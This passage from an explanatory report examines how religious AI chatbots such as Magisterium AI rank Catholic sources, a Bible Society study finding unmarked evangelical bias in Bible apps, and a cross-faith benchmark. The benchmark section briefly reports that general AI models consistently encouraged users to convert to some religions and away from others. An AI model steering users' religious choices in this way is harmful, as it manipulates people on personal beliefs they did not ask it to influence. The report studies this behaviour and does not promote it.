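Ang prefers Magisterium AI's answer to ChatGPT's, which was that an ordination by such an abbot would be invalid. Ang points out that the Church has never declared these ordinations invalid. Google's Gemini had declined to answer the first two questions, but Ang considers its reply to this one about as good as Magisterium AI's. One question per subject, judged by one person, is too little evidence to rank the systems, but the source is clearly missing from the answer.

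### How to rank the sources

Ang doesn't want to restrict the collection to official documents, because the Church has never ruled on most questions about scripture and history. When asked why the Holy Spirit came only after Jesus's ascension, Magisterium AI gave a long, vague answer citing three official texts. Ang found a better explanation in two paragraphs on the website of Catholic Answers, the organisation behind Father Justin. Commentary often contains the best answer, so the system has to be able to use it while showing who wrote it.

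For choosing among documents, Ang proposes three priorities.

*Recency* puts newer documents before older ones. The 1983 Code of Canon Law replaced the 1917 Code, for example, and the system should quote the revised version of the Catechism's paragraph on the death penalty. Favoring newer documents would also have helped with the question on same-sex blessings.

*Authority* corrects for older texts that can carry more weight. Ang would put Augustine before Isidore of Seville, and Aquinas before many later theologians. These examples concern scholarly standing, which is different from official rank. Aquinas is a greater theologian than most popes, but a pope's encyclical is official teaching and the *Summa* isn't. A developer would need to store scholarly standing and official rank separately.

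*Form* concerns outdated ways of expressing a view. In July 2023 a user asked why women can't be ordained, and Magisterium AI cited a statement attributed to Aquinas that women are in a "state of subjection". It comes from a supplement his followers compiled after his death. By May 2025 the system based its answer on a papal letter and the Catechism instead. This answer better reflects current teaching, but someone studying the history of the argument would still need the old passage, with its date and origin.

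The priorities can conflict, and Ang leaves developers to decide how to combine them. In Zagano's test, ranking by recency alone would have put the two recent articles above the Code, while ranking by authority would have put the Code and the synod's document first. Ang's examples also show how easily a document can be ranked wrongly. The article presents a 2007 text on unbaptised infants as "magisterial teaching", but the International Theological Commission, which published the text, only advises the Vatican, and its texts don't normally count as official teaching.

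Just over 4% of the user comments, which would be roughly 15 people, asked for the system to distinguish between documents. Others wanted to choose the sources themselves. Ang found that naming a document in the question sometimes worked, as when an answer about a letter by John Paul II cited only that letter. Asking Magisterium AI to exclude a document did not work. It cited *Fiducia Supplicans*, the 2023 declaration on blessings, after being told to disregard it, even in its slower "Reasoning Mode".

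Scholarly Mode is the closest thing to a ranking of sources that Longbeard advertises. If the ordinary mode searches only official documents, its answers shouldn't cite journal articles. Zagano doesn't say which mode she used, so her test doesn't show whether this separation works. Even if it does, it would still group a dogma with a papal interview. Longbeard could also print the author, date and rank beside each reference. A program could flag any answer that uses a word like "definitively" when no cited passage ranks as definitive.

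### Bible chatbots that lean evangelical

Magisterium AI at least makes clear which Church it speaks for. Many Bible chatbots don't name a tradition. Kurlberg, Schwáb and colleagues (2026) examined which one they follow in *AI, Bible Apps and Theological Bias*, a pilot study for the Bible Society, a British charity. They tested four Bible apps on questions that Christians answer differently. Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* lists five chatbots, including ChatGPT, so ChatGPT may not be counted among the four.

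Each chatbot got six questions, three about biblical theology and three asking for an explanation of particular verses, according to Creighton (2026) in *Bible Society backs testing of chatbots on scripture*. Rees Green gives three of the questions in *Chatbots have ‘evangelical’ bias, says Bible Society*. One asked how best to interpret the Bible, another was about equality between the sexes, and the third was "What does Exodus 3-4 mean in my context?"

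The researchers disguised their location so the chatbots would treat them as users in different countries. They graded the answers on criteria that included attention to the author's intention, literary content, application to daily life and the use of scripture to interpret scripture. Evangelicals particularly value several of these criteria, so a high score could be a sign of the bias the study was looking for.

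The researchers found "a clear leaning towards evangelical theologies", and the chatbots tended to be conservative on sexuality. Many answers presented one way of reading as definitive and hardly mentioned readings based on history, the sacraments or church tradition. The researchers criticize the chatbots for ignoring alternatives without giving a reason and for using their own methods inconsistently, though they accept that no interpretation is neutral.

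If an app answers the question about equality with only an evangelical reading, it presents commentary as the content of the Bible, much as some Islamic assistants present one school's ruling as the position of Islam. A Catholic or Orthodox reader might notice this, but a newcomer to Christianity would have no reason to suspect it.

The lean may come partly from the material used to build each app. BibleGPT's training included non-denominational evangelical Bible studies, Rees Green reports. ChatGPT has no such specialisation, but its pious tone surprised the researchers. One answer began "Ah, the Bible!" The study can show that unmarked evangelical answers occur, but with six questions and a handful of chatbots, it is too small to estimate reliably how common they are.

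A larger project compares how general AI models treat different faiths. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* reports that models consistently encouraged conversion to some religions and away from others. When people asked ethical questions without mentioning religion, nearly all the models left religion out of their answers, although most of the 1,125 Americans surveyed expected religious perspectives.

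Sanders wants the Vatican to help create a test of how faithful AI models are to Catholic teaching. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV approved a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican bodies, and Sanders suggested that it draw on the Church's scholars and universities to help create the test (Shiner, 2026, *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*). Crux, the news site that published the article, discloses that Longbeard is a long-standing sponsor. Longbeard has an interest in a test on which a Catholic product might beat ChatGPT, but a Vatican body would be better placed than a company to decide what rank a teaching has. To catch the error Zagano reported, the test would have to grade that rank separately from the ruling. An answer that women can't currently be ordained as deacons would get full marks for the ruling, but would lose marks for the rank if it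 called the teaching definitive.
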